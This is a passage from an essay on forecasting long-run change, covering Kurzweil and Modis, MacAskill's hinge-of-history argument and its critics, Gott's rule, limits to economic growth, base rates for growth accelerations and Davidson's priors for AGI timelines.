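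A few forecasters have a record that others can check. According to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, an online community reviewed 105 predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for the following twenty years and judged 24% accurate and 67% false. Some of his earlier predictions for 2009 had failed by 2012 but came true by 2020, which suggests that he was often right about the direction of change but expected it too soon.

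Modis, who expects growth to level off, made the opposite mistake in 2005, when he predicted that internet use would stop growing at about 72%. Fisher and Severini report that it has reached about 92% in the United States and is still rising, though they add that Modis did not present his figure as a firm scientific forecast. Each forecaster erred in the direction that his own theory of history would suggest, but the two records are too small and too different to show how common such mistakes are.

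### How views of history divide experts on AI

Fisher and Severini argue that the same thing happens in debates about AI. They call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists", and people who doubt this "sceptics". In their account, experts in both groups may know equally well how current systems work, but they disagree about whether machines can be truly intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technology tends to speed up.

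Kurzweil and Modis disagree about the last of these. Kurzweil accepts that every technology eventually levels off, following an S-shaped curve, but thinks that each new technology's curve is steeper than the last, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Modis thinks that progress as a whole follows a single S-shaped curve. It is hard to tell the two views apart from early data, because on a standard S-shaped curve the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth when the quantity is a tenth of the way to its ceiling. The growth rate has fallen by half at the halfway point, but nobody knows in advance where that is.

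Fisher and Severini describe technological progress as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the unsolved problems that hold up progress elsewhere. If bottlenecks grow faster, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth is steady, and if innovations grow faster, progress keeps accelerating. The economists they cite estimate that research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, halves about every 13 years. This is evidence of growing bottlenecks, although more research effort can make up for them.

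Some experts prefer to forecast only a few years ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years and predicted much smaller effects than the transformationalists do. A short forecast doesn't depend on a grand theory of history, but it can miss slow changes. For example, someone in 1770 forecasting steam's effect on the British economy over the next ten years would have been right to predict almost none.

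Surveys of experts can rest on the same assumptions. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used surveys rather than Kurzweil's arguments to estimate when machines would match human intelligence. Fisher and Severini suspect that the people surveyed had already absorbed Kurzweil's view of progress. They note that the response rate was 31% and that about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators. As with the milestone lists, many similar answers may provide little independent evidence.

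Past growth rates, technology costs and forecasting records can make a view of progress more or less likely, even if they can't prove it. Fisher and Severini therefore go too far when they say that none of these disagreements is open to scientific proof. They are more convincing on how beliefs about history affect what people do. If companies and governments think that human-level AI is inevitable, each has a strong reason to build it first, and their competition can make it arrive sooner.

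## The argument that we should not expect to live at a special time

Even an unbiased forecaster would have a reason to doubt that the present is special. A vast number of people may live after us, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important moment in all of history fell within our lifetimes. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it might. In 2011 he wrote that we "live during the hinge of history", and his first reason was that the world had never changed so fast.

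Another philosopher, MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues against this. His main argument has five steps:

1. If humanity survives the next few centuries, an enormous number of people will live after us.
2. Only a few of all these people can be among the most influential.
3. Before looking at any evidence, we should treat ourselves as a random draw from everyone who ever lives.
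4. Our starting probability of being among the most influential, known as the prior, should therefore be tiny.
5. The evidence that we are among them is too weak to overcome such a small prior.

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. He chose this definition because he wants to know whether altruists should give now or save. At a return of 5% a year, savings grow 17,000-fold in 200 years, so giving now makes sense only if today's opportunities are unusually good.

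Influence in this sense is different from importance. In an earlier blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) suggests that the twentieth century could have been more important than the seventeenth, even though one altruist could have achieved more in the seventeenth because far fewer people were alive. Influence also depends on knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, was not influential.

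Either of two views, if true, would make ours the most influential time in history. The first is that we live in a "time of perils", when we have weapons that could destroy us but not yet the wisdom to control them. The second is that someone will soon be able to lock in their values for the rest of history, most likely through artificial intelligence that surpasses humans.

### A prior of one in a hundred million

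The third step of the argument is the self-sampling assumption, which MacAskill takes from Nick Bostrom. If m out of n people have some property, your prior probability of having it is m/n. For example, the prior probability that a given Scot is one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million.

MacAskill applies this argument to the chance of being among the million most influential people ever. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. Even with only a billion people per century, a tenth of today's level, another 10,000 trillion people would live in that time. Settling one star in a thousand in our galaxy would raise the number to a trillion trillion, and the prior probability of being among the million most influential would be one in a million trillion. Even if only a hundred trillion people are to come, it is one in 100 million.

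Evidence can raise a prior, and the Bayes factor measures by how much. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. A clinical trial that barely reaches statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology deserve much more weight than one good trial.

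In the 2019 post, he estimated how strong such arguments could be. If one of the past hundred centuries had wrongly looked like the hinge of history to the people living in it, the false-alarm rate would be 1% and the Bayes factor at most 100. He considers this estimate generous, since the rise of Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars could all have looked like the hinge. Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, told his ruler that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

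People rightly believe some very improbable things. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet we believe what we see when someone deals it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks that seeming to live at the hinge of history is like the perfect order, because there is a ready alternative explanation, which is that people find their own time more vivid than any other.

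### Has influence been rising?

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that knowledge is still growing, so later generations should be able to use our resources better than we can. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew almost nothing about threats to human survival, and held moral views that most people now reject. MacAskill thinks such a person would have done more good by passing money on to us than by spending it. He thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of people in 1920 and 1970.

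The recent part of this trend is doubtful. The 2019 post claimed that an altruist a few decades ago would not have thought of the risks from AI or engineered diseases. The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the comments that Alan Turing and other pioneers had discussed the dangers of AI, and that people had feared germ warfare since the early twentieth century. He thought 1960 might have been a better time to work on such risks, because the first people in a field usually achieve more than those who join later. MacAskill conceded that his claim was too strong and probably wrong. In the later chapter, he accepts that people could have known about these risks in 1970 but still ranks that year below today.

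Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, raises a more basic problem. The choice between spending and saving depends on how much more good one does than the other. Suppose a unit of money did one unit of good in 1900 and does ten today, whether spent or saved. Influence, as MacAskill defines it, would have risen tenfold, but there would have been no reason to prefer saving at either date.

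Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear, because MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count shaping a society's values as spending. The two arguments are also hard to reconcile, because the second requires us to be more influential than everyone before us, and self-sampling makes that improbable.

### What the prior leaves out

Parfit thought our time mattered because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that civilisation will survive and spread to the stars. Mogensen points out that if we knew this version was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction. He suggests assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which is compatible with a serious risk of extinction.

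Uncertainty about how many people will live in the future makes the prior much larger. Suppose that either 10 million or 10 trillion more people will live, with equal probability. If the smaller number is right, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in ten, so the overall chance is about 5%. Using the average of about 5 trillion people would instead give a chance of one in 5 million. In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% probability that the 7.7 billion people alive today are the last. This possibility alone gives a prior of about one in 77,000, more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure.

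Nearly all of that probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. In a note he added to his post in 2020, MacAskill says he is arguing against the combined claim that the future is enormous and that we are at its hinge. The prior for that claim remains very small. Still, Mogensen's calculation shows that self-sampling gives us no reason to dismiss the idea that we live in unusual danger.

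In a comment on MacAskill's post, the philosopher Toby Ord objects that this way of setting priors seems to imply a near-zero chance of extinction in the next century, before anyone has examined the risks. If humanity did die out in that time, it would hardly be surprising for this century or the next to be the most influential, so a near-zero prior for influence seems to require a near-zero prior for extinction.

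Self-sampling would also make it very unlikely that we live early in history. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If a trillion trillion people ever live, a random person has a one in 10 trillion chance of being among the first 100 billion. Yet if humanity does have that future, we are certainly among those first 100 billion. Ordinary historical evidence can therefore overcome a prior far smaller than one in 100 million.

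Living early also affects how influential we are likely to be. MacAskill accepts that people on a single planet, with a small economy and almost instant communication, may have unusual power over the future, and he says this calls for a "major update". If there is a 10% chance that the million most influential people are all among the first 100 billion, our chance of being one of them rises from one in a million trillion to one in a million. Most of the disagreement is then about that 10%, which we can't check by self-sampling.

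One commenter on the post drew the opposite conclusion. Living this early in a long history would be an astonishing coincidence, the commenter argued, so perhaps the future is short or early people have no special influence.

### Ord's prior favours early times

Ord thinks MacAskill is wrong to spread the probability evenly over all of history. Extinction can happen only once, and permanent control by one set of values would prevent any later change of control, so such events are more likely to come early than late. Under Ord's rule, if an event has not happened in n periods, its chance of happening in the next is about 1/n, or half that in the version he prefers. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is one in 2,000 or one in 4,000. Ord prefers to count lifetimes instead of centuries, and he estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever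 lived is alive now, which makes the chance 5% or 2.5%.

The table shows how much evidence each prior requires. The third and fourth rows come from MacAskill's 2019 post, in which he estimated that civilisation would last a million centuries on average, then considered only the first tenth of that period.

| Prior | Starting probability | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% | Probability after a Bayes factor of 100 |
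|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling, a trillion trillion people | 1 in 10^18 | About 10^17 | 1 in 10^16 |
| Self-sampling, a hundred trillion people | 1 in 100 million | 11 million | 1 in a million |
| Self-sampling, a million centuries | 1 in a million | 110,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Self-sampling, 100,000 centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ord, counting centuries | 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 440 to 220 | 2.4% to 4.8% |
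| Ord, counting lifetimes | 2.5% to 5% | 4.3 to 2.1 | 72% to 84% |

Two people who agree completely about the evidence could therefore end up with probabilities of one in a million and 84%. These would be for slightly different claims, since MacAskill's priors are for being among the most influential people or in the most influential century, while Ord's is for a decisive event happening for the first time.

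MacAskill objects that Ord's rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. The first person ever to live would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even if they knew billions would follow. If only three people ever lived, the rule would give them probabilities of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the most influential, which add up to only 3/4. The results also depend on whether the count starts with the first humans, the first mammals or the Industrial Revolution. Ord replies that he would use the rule only if the future population is very uncertain or if an early event rules out later ones. He adds that the starting date matters less when counting people, because early populations were small.

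Ord concedes a more serious problem, which is that the simpler version of his rule, counting by centuries, gives only a one in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without the event. Self-sampling has the opposite problem because, as another commenter noted, spreading probability evenly over a very long history would have made it extremely unlikely that life would reach the Moon in humanity's first million years.

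The result of combining the two priors depends on when the weights are assigned. If each gets half the weight today, Ord's one in 2,000 contributes one in 4,000, far more than self-sampling does. But if each had half the weight at the start of human history, 2,000 uneventful centuries would have cut the weight on Ord's prior to about one in 2,000, and it would now contribute only about one in 4 million. Ord accepts that the second method may be better, and that it would reduce or remove his prior's advantage.

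### Gott's rule and the choice of observers

Ord notes that his prior gives the same kind of answer as a rule the astrophysicist Richard Gott published in 1993. Gott's argument is called Copernican, after the astronomer who showed that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe. If we have no reason to think we are seeing something at a special point in its life, there is a 1% chance that it is in the first 1% of its life, a 50% chance that it is in the first half, and so on.

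The rule uses how long something has lasted to forecast how much longer it will last. The future will be more than k times as long as the past only if we are in the first 1/(1 + k) of the total duration, and the rule gives this a probability of 1/(1 + k). With k = 1, there is an even chance that the future will be at least as long as the past. Leaving out the first and last 2.5% of the total duration gives a 95% chance that the future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past.

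The answer depends heavily on what we count. The table applies the rule in 2026, assuming ten billion new people per century.

| What we count | Total so far | Middle estimate of what remains | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years with humans | 200,000 | 200,000 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years |
| Human lives | 100 billion | 100 billion lives, or 1,000 years | 26 to 39,000 years |
| Years in which people have known Gott's rule | 33 | 33 years | 10 months to 1,300 years |

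The rule gives us no way to choose between the rows. Counting lives rather than years shortens the middle estimate 200-fold, because so many people have lived recently. The third row gives an estimate only of how long people who know the rule will exist, but someone who thinks we should compare ourselves only with such people would use it. The rule also works only if we know nothing else relevant. For example, we know roughly how long people live, so we don't give someone who has just turned 100 an even chance of reaching 200.

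Self-sampling gives the chance of living this early for a given total number of people, but Gott's forecast also requires a prior for that total. The doomsday argument combines the two. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, with equal probability. Being about the 100 billionth person is a thousand times as probable in the smaller case, so we should be 99.9% confident that the total is 200 billion.

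Some philosophers, including MacAskill, add a second principle, the self-indication assumption, which gives worlds with more people proportionally more prior weight. It makes the larger total a thousand times as probable to begin with, which exactly cancels the doomsday argument. It doesn't settle whether we are among the most influential people, even in the larger world.

Under Gott's rule, the chance that another trillion trillion people will live is only one in 10 trillion, so the huge future in the first step of MacAskill's argument would be very unlikely. But Ord points out that a future ten times as large is only about ten times less likely, which makes the *expected* number of future people infinite. A long future can therefore be important even if the rule makes it improbable.

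### Why 2% growth cannot last 10,000 years

If civilisation lasts a very long time, physical limits on growth make it nearly certain that our era is special in at least one way, its growth rate. This is almost the opposite of the conclusion that we should not expect to live at a special time.

The argument comes from Hanson's *Limits to growth* (2009). *The future of growth*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, quotes his observation that an economy doubling every 15 years would grow by a factor of 10^200 in 10,000 years, while our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms.

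In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, assumes a slower growth rate of 2% a year, roughly the rate in frontier economies. An economy growing that fast becomes ten times as large every 116 years. After 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Even at the speed of light, nobody could get beyond the galaxy in that time. Karnofsky's high estimate for the number of atoms in the galaxy is 5.4 × 10^69, so each atom would have to support about six of today's world economies.

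After 10,000 years of 2% annual growth, the economy would be 10^86 times its current size, or about 2 × 10^16 of today's world economies per atom. MacAskill's figure of 10^19 doesn't match Karnofsky's count of atoms, but the difference hardly matters. If the limit were a million times higher, 2% growth would reach it only 700 years later. At 1% a year, growth would reach the original limit in about 16,000 years.

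The obvious objection is that economic value doesn't need more matter. A better song uses no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom*, replies with a deliberately extreme example. Suppose that the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy were a person enjoying a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2% would pass even that total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.)

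He concedes that this doesn't prove such growth impossible. Ord suggested in 2009 that there might be economies of scale in consciousness, so the value of a mind could grow faster than the matter it uses. Karnofsky also assumes that each 2% is a real 2% gain in everything people value. Measured growth may not work like that because, as Horii argues, measured income can keep growing by a steady percentage even if no single product improves exponentially. The calculation is therefore much stronger as a limit on physical production than on published growth rates.

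Energy would limit growth sooner. Karnofsky cites an estimate that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would match the Sun's output within 1,400 years and the output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500.

A limit on growth can be relevant today even if it is thousands of years away. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky tries to see the present as an observer billions of years old would, and to such an observer growth at today's rate has only just begun. If growth at this rate can last no more than about 82 centuries, ours should be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time, unless collapses repeatedly give the economy room to grow again. If civilisation lasts a billion years, or 10 million centuries, only about one century in 120,000 can have such growth.

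### Fast growth and great influence are separate claims

Parfit treated the speed of change as a reason to think that we live at the hinge of history. But whether growth is unusually fast is a different question from whether this is the most influential time, and the evidence for unusually fast growth is much better. Self-sampling gives a prior of about one in 120,000 that we live in one of the fastest-growing centuries. We can still be confident that we do, because historical records show that growth was slower in nearly all of the past and the atom calculation shows that it must be slower in nearly all of a long future. Nobody can measure influence in this way, because it depends on what happens in the distant future.

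MacAskill's two arguments are only about influence, so they give no reason to doubt a measured growth rate or a forecast that growth will rise. Gott's rule estimates how long something will last, so it doesn't directly address influence or growth. The atom calculation is mainly about growth, but it applies to a whole era rather than to the last few decades. It would have worked equally well in 1900, when American income per person was already growing at about 2% a year, so it can't show that progress has sped up since.

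Fast growth gives some support to claims that we live at an unusually influential time, and MacAskill calls this the strongest argument for them. The future may depend on how people handle a few critical technologies, and they are more likely to invent one while technology is advancing quickly. He suggests that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10% chance that we are among the most influential 10,000 years. Spread evenly over those hundred centuries, 10% gives this century a 0.1% chance. This is 10,000 times the self-sampling prior for a history of 10 million centuries, and at the bottom of the 0.1% to 1% range that he tentatively gave in 2019. A higher figure would need a reason to single out this century from the fast-growing ones that may follow it.

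Rapid change can also make a time less influential. MacAskill points out that long-term plans are easier to make and carry out in a stable world. Several of his candidates for highly influential times in the past, including the birth of the major religions and the drafting of the American constitution, came when incomes were growing far more slowly than they are now. John Adams, later an American president, believed that his country's new institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years" and that it was therefore vital to get them right at the start.

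## Turning the record into a probability

Economists can count past accelerations in growth, though nobody can count past hinges of history. Dividing the number of accelerations by the number of chances for one to happen gives a base rate. To estimate the probability that world growth will accelerate again in the next hundred years, a forecaster has to decide what counts as an acceleration, which part of history to use, and whether to measure that history in years or in something else, a choice that alone can change the answer twentyfold.

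### Fixing the event in advance

Two people with the same facts can disagree about whether something happened if they didn't define it beforehand. *Base rates and reference classes* includes an exercise on estimating the probability that the US Food and Drug Administration approves Paxlovid, a Covid drug, by 1 January 2022. The agency authorised the drug for emergency use in December 2021 but did not fully approve it until 2023, so forecasters on both sides could claim to be right.

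Suppose an acceleration in the world economy is a rise of at least tenfold in the average growth rate of output, lasting at least a century. In the figures that Roodman compiled, output grew by an average of 0.00035% a year before 10,000 BCE, 0.05% from then until 1820, and 2.3% since. By this definition there have been two accelerations, one with farming and one with industry. Lowering the threshold to threefold would also count an apparent acceleration around 1000 CE, from 0.04% a year to 0.17%, which is doubtful because it depends on the disputed population estimate for 1 CE.

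The high threshold also means that a third acceleration would require growth of more than 20% a year, with world output doubling in less than four years. A rise in growth from 3% to 6% would be a smaller and probably more common event, and estimating its probability would require a separate count of past cases.

Anyone who chooses the threshold already knows about farming and industry, but a forecaster can still set it before looking at the figures for recent years, which are the ones in dispute.

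### Years, doublings and births

Take all of history since 10,000 BCE as the reference class. Two accelerations in about 12,000 years is one every 6,000 years, so we should expect 0.017 of them in a century. If they happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is

chance = 1 − e^(−expected number)

which is 1.6%. This assumes that a year in the Bronze Age offered as good a chance of an acceleration as a year now. Very little changed in most Bronze Age years, so we may do better to measure history by how much happened.

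One such measure is the number of times world output has doubled. In 1990 dollars, output rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73,640 billion in 2019. That is a 46,000-fold increase, or 15.5 doublings, and growth since 2019 brings the total to about 15.8. Two accelerations in 15.8 doublings is a rate of 0.127 per doubling. A century of growth at 2.5% a year would add 3.6 doublings, so we should expect 0.45 accelerations in that time. The chance of at least one is 36%.

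Human births give a third measure. Roodman's population figures imply that people have lived a combined total of about 1,370 billion years since 10,000 BCE. If there were 40 births a year for every thousand people before 1950 and 25 since, about 49 billion people have been born since 10,000 BCE. The table assumes another 10 billion births in the next century.

| Clock | Amount since 10,000 BCE | Amount in the next century | Chance of an acceleration | Accelerations expected between 1 million and 10,000 BCE |
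|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 12,025 | 100 | 1.6% | 165 |
| Doublings of world output | 15.8 | 3.6 | 36% | 0.6 |
| Births | 49 billion | 10 billion | 34% | 1.4 |

The right clock is the one on which accelerations would happen at a steady rate. Two events are too few to show which one that is, but the much longer period before farming gives some evidence. If accelerations happened once every 6,000 years, there would have been about 165 of them between 1 million and 10,000 BCE. The figures for that period are very poor, but even a few lasting tenfold rises in growth would be visible in them. On the other two clocks, we would expect about one acceleration or none, which is consistent with the figures.

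Extending the record to the whole million years lowers the chance for the next century from 1.6% to 0.02% if we measure time in calendar years, but only from 36% to 29% if we measure it in doublings. The calendar estimate depends so heavily on where the record starts that it is not much use, which is a good reason to reject calendar years as the measure.

There are also theoretical reasons to use births or doublings as the clock. Kremer argues that more people have more ideas, which is a reason to count births. Doublings make sense because discoveries get harder. If each step forward takes a fixed percentage more effort than the last, accelerations should depend on proportional growth, not on the number of people. Christiano similarly holds that each doubling brings some chance of an acceleration.

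The doublings clock also has weaknesses. Most past doublings came from population growth, which the UN expects to end this century, and doublings that come from copying existing technology may be less likely to produce a breakthrough. The clock's forecast of accelerations also depends on a forecast of ordinary growth. If the world economy grows by 1.5% a year instead of 2.5%, the chance of an acceleration over the century falls from 36% to 24%. Errors in the ancient figures matter much less, since doubling or halving the estimate for 10,000 BCE changes the total of 16 doublings by only one.

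### How much two events can support

With only two events, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower than the observed one. A 95% interval runs from the lowest rate at which two or more events would still have a 2.5% chance of happening to the highest rate at which two or fewer would. These rates correspond to 0.24 and 7.2 expected events since 10,000 BCE. The chance of an acceleration in the next century is therefore between 5% and 80% on the doublings clock, and between 0.2% and 5.8% on the calendar clock.

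Starting the record at 10,000 BCE also biases the estimate upwards. Historians usually start there because farming began at about that time, so the record was certain to contain at least one acceleration. If accelerations happen once every 12,000 years on average, someone who starts a 12,000-year count at an acceleration, and includes it, will count two on average, double the true rate. Leaving out the event that opens the record corrects this bias and leaves one acceleration in 15.8 doublings.

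Even the Industrial Revolution is not quite a random observation, because without it there would be no economists with long data series to ask how often growth accelerates.

With so few events, the probability also depends on what the forecaster believed before counting them. The traditional choice is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials, as if the forecaster had already seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. For example, if the sun has risen on all of the last N days, the chance that it rises tomorrow is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

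The rule has a flaw when the events happen in continuous time, because the forecaster has to decide how long a trial is. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, propose a correction. If S events have happened in a period T, their version gives

chance of no event in the next t = (1 + t/T)^(−S)

The result is the same whether time is measured in years, months or days, because only the ratio of t to T matters. If no events have happened yet, the formula uses one imaginary event, which makes the result identical to Gott's rule from the previous section.

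| Method | Calendar years | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|
| Two events at a fixed rate | 1.6% | 36% |
| Two events, Sevilla and Erdil's rule | 1.6% | 33% |
| Two events, Laplace's rule with very short trials | 2.5% | 46% |
| One event (farming left out), Sevilla and Erdil's rule | 0.8% | 18% |
| 95% interval for two events | 0.2% to 5.8% | 5% to 80% |

On the doublings clock, reasonable methods give probabilities from about a sixth to almost a half, but the result still depends more on the choice of clock than on the method.

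### A prior for something that has never happened

The count is zero for events that would be entirely new. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, considers one such event, the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He asks what someone should have believed in 2021 if they had been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and had learned each year only how much effort went into the research and that nobody had yet built AGI.

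If each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. But it would also have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten years. If each month counts as one trial, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* makes the same criticism, that the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events because it starts from 50%.

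Davidson's solution is to choose a more sensible starting point. He calls it the first-trial probability, meaning the chance of success in the first year of research. If that is 1/N and n years have passed without success, his preferred version gives

chance of success in the next m years = m / (N − 1 + n + m)

His central estimate is 1/300. After 64 years of failure, that makes the chance of success in the following 16 years 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. An estimate of 1/100 gives 8.9%, and 1/1000 gives 1.5%.

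Past failure lowers the estimate surprisingly little. If the annual chance of AGI starts at 1/300, 64 years without AGI lower it only to 1/364. Davidson concludes that anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have expected, before research started, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. This is true within his framework, but the framework leaves out what researchers learned during those 64 years, which could be a much better reason for doubt than the failure itself.

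He bases the first-trial probability on four reference classes.

| Reference class | Suggested annual chance | Davidson's reasoning | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; perhaps 1/300 or 1/50 | 11 past successes took a median of 75 years | Most |
| Technologies that would transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Two such events so far, with chances proportional to technological progress | Somewhat |
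| Important technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 or 1/300 | Otherwise we should expect too many breakthroughs per decade | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | How long past conjectures took to resolve | Least |

The best data are for mathematical conjectures, which Davidson considers the least relevant class. The class he considers most relevant leaves out fields that failed, and he tried to adjust for this in his estimate of 1/300. He describes all four arguments as fairly weak.

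The transformative technologies resemble the accelerations in the worked example. Davidson also counts two past events, but he measures history by the growth of French income per person, which he uses as a stand-in for progress at the frontier. A chance of 1/130 a year is about 54% over a century. This is an upper limit for AGI, because some other invention could be the next to transform society.

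Davidson then tries other definitions of a trial. One is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. Another is a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. Both quantities were growing fast, so many more trials would fit into the years before 2036. His central estimate rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research time and 15% with computing power.

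He also considers the view that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BCE. If every year since then counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 0.22%. If he instead weights years by economic growth, the period before 1956 counts as 220 trials rather than almost 7,000, and the chance rises to 2.7%. The worked example has the same problem with calendar years.

Davidson's overall estimate is 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. It combines the three clocks with a small chance that AGI is impossible. He chose the starting weights by intuition, then reduced each clock's weight according to how surprising the failure to build AGI so far would be under that clock.

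### Objections to Davidson's prior

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the method "useless" because a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. The objection is fair if we take the trials literally, because research is not a yearly lottery. But the first-trial probability also expresses a belief about a longer period. A value of 1/300 means about a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years. People can debate that figure without taking the trials literally, though they may still have no good grounds for choosing it.

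*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* also objects that trials are not independent, since technology improves and success should become more likely over time. Davidson tested this with models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. These models gave much lower probabilities at first, but after a few decades their results were within a factor of two of those from his simpler model. This happened because the models contained no information about how many steps were left, so there could be just one.

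If the method works for AGI, it should also work for other ambitious technologies. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* mentions mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, and medicine that extends life faster than people age. If each had a 1/300 chance of success per year, ten such technologies would produce about one success every 30 years. That seems possible, but a 1/50 chance would mean one every five years, which is much harder to believe. Davidson uses a similar argument to set upper limits for his third reference class.

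Another commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests counting the people interested in when AGI will arrive. If their number keeps growing exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them will live during the last doubling, so a random member of the group should expect AGI soon. But members of any growing movement could reason this way at any time, even if their goal was centuries away or impossible.

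The method's main weakness, according to Davidson, is that it ignores how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are approaching it. He thought this made its probabilities of AGI in the next few years too high, because the AI systems of 2021 were far less capable than AGI. It would make them too low once systems came close.

### Adding evidence about the present

Suppose an indicator, such as a surge in investment or productivity, gives an alarm in 90% of periods when growth is accelerating and in 10% of ordinary periods. With a prior of 1%, we expect 10 accelerations in 1,000 periods. The indicator gives an alarm in 9 of them, but also in 99 of the 990 ordinary periods. Only 9 of the 108 alarms are real, so the probability that growth is accelerating after an alarm is about 8%.

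With a prior of 30%, there are 300 real accelerations and 700 ordinary periods. The indicator gives 270 correct alarms and 70 false ones, so the probability after an alarm is 79%. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, with a Bayes factor of 90/10, or 9.

The prior and the evidence must cover the same period. The worked example gave a probability for the next hundred years, but people who call recent progress exceptional usually mean that an acceleration began in the last ten years or so. A decade has far fewer chances for an acceleration to begin, so the prior is lower. If output grows by 3% a year, Sevilla and Erdil's rule gives a prior for a decade of 5.2% on the doublings clock and 0.17% on the calendar clock.

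| Prior | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17% (one decade, calendar years) | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5.2% (one decade, doublings) | 33% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 79% | 4.5% |

Even on the more favourable clock, this good indicator leaves a recent acceleration less likely than not.

Real indicators are probably worse. Historians can estimate an indicator's false alarm rate from the many booms that faded, but they have only two real accelerations from which to estimate its detection rate. Even if an indicator would have detected both, the 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from 16% to 100%. Steam barely showed up in national accounts for decades, so an indicator that relies on them might detect only 20% of accelerations early on. If its false alarm rate were still 10%, its Bayes factor would be 2, and an alarm would raise a 30% prior to 46%.

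### Many series and movable start dates

An analyst who checks enough indicators will probably find one that gives an alarm. If each has a 10% false-alarm rate and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among k indicators is 1 − 0.9^k. With ten indicators, the chance is 65%. The table shows how much weaker the evidence is when a reader learns only that at least one indicator gave an alarm.

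| Indicators checked | Chance of at least one false alarm | A 1% prior becomes | A 30% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 79% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4% | 51% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5% | 40% |
| 20 | 88% | 1.1% | 33% |

This is a serious problem for claims about technology, because there are thousands of things to measure and people share the interesting graphs. AI Impacts encountered a version of this problem when it searched for jumps.

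An analyst with ten independent indicators can keep the overall false-alarm rate below 10% by setting a stricter threshold that allows each one only 1%, although this will also miss more real accelerations. Reporting all the results, including the indicators that gave no alarm, is better. If ten independent indicators would each detect 90% of accelerations and only one gives an alarm, the results together are overwhelming evidence against an acceleration, but readers of an article about that one alarm would get the opposite impression.

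In practice, indicators overlap because investment, share prices and company revenues can all rise in the same boom. Ten alarms may therefore provide little more information than one or two. Overlap makes it less likely that at least one indicator will raise an alarm by chance, but it also makes agreement between indicators weaker evidence.

Choosing the start date after seeing the data has a similar effect, as in the search for structural breaks in national records. If an analyst tests for a change in growth since each of the last ten years, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, and reports the most striking result, the overall risk of a false alarm is about 19%. With twenty possible start dates, it is about 25%.

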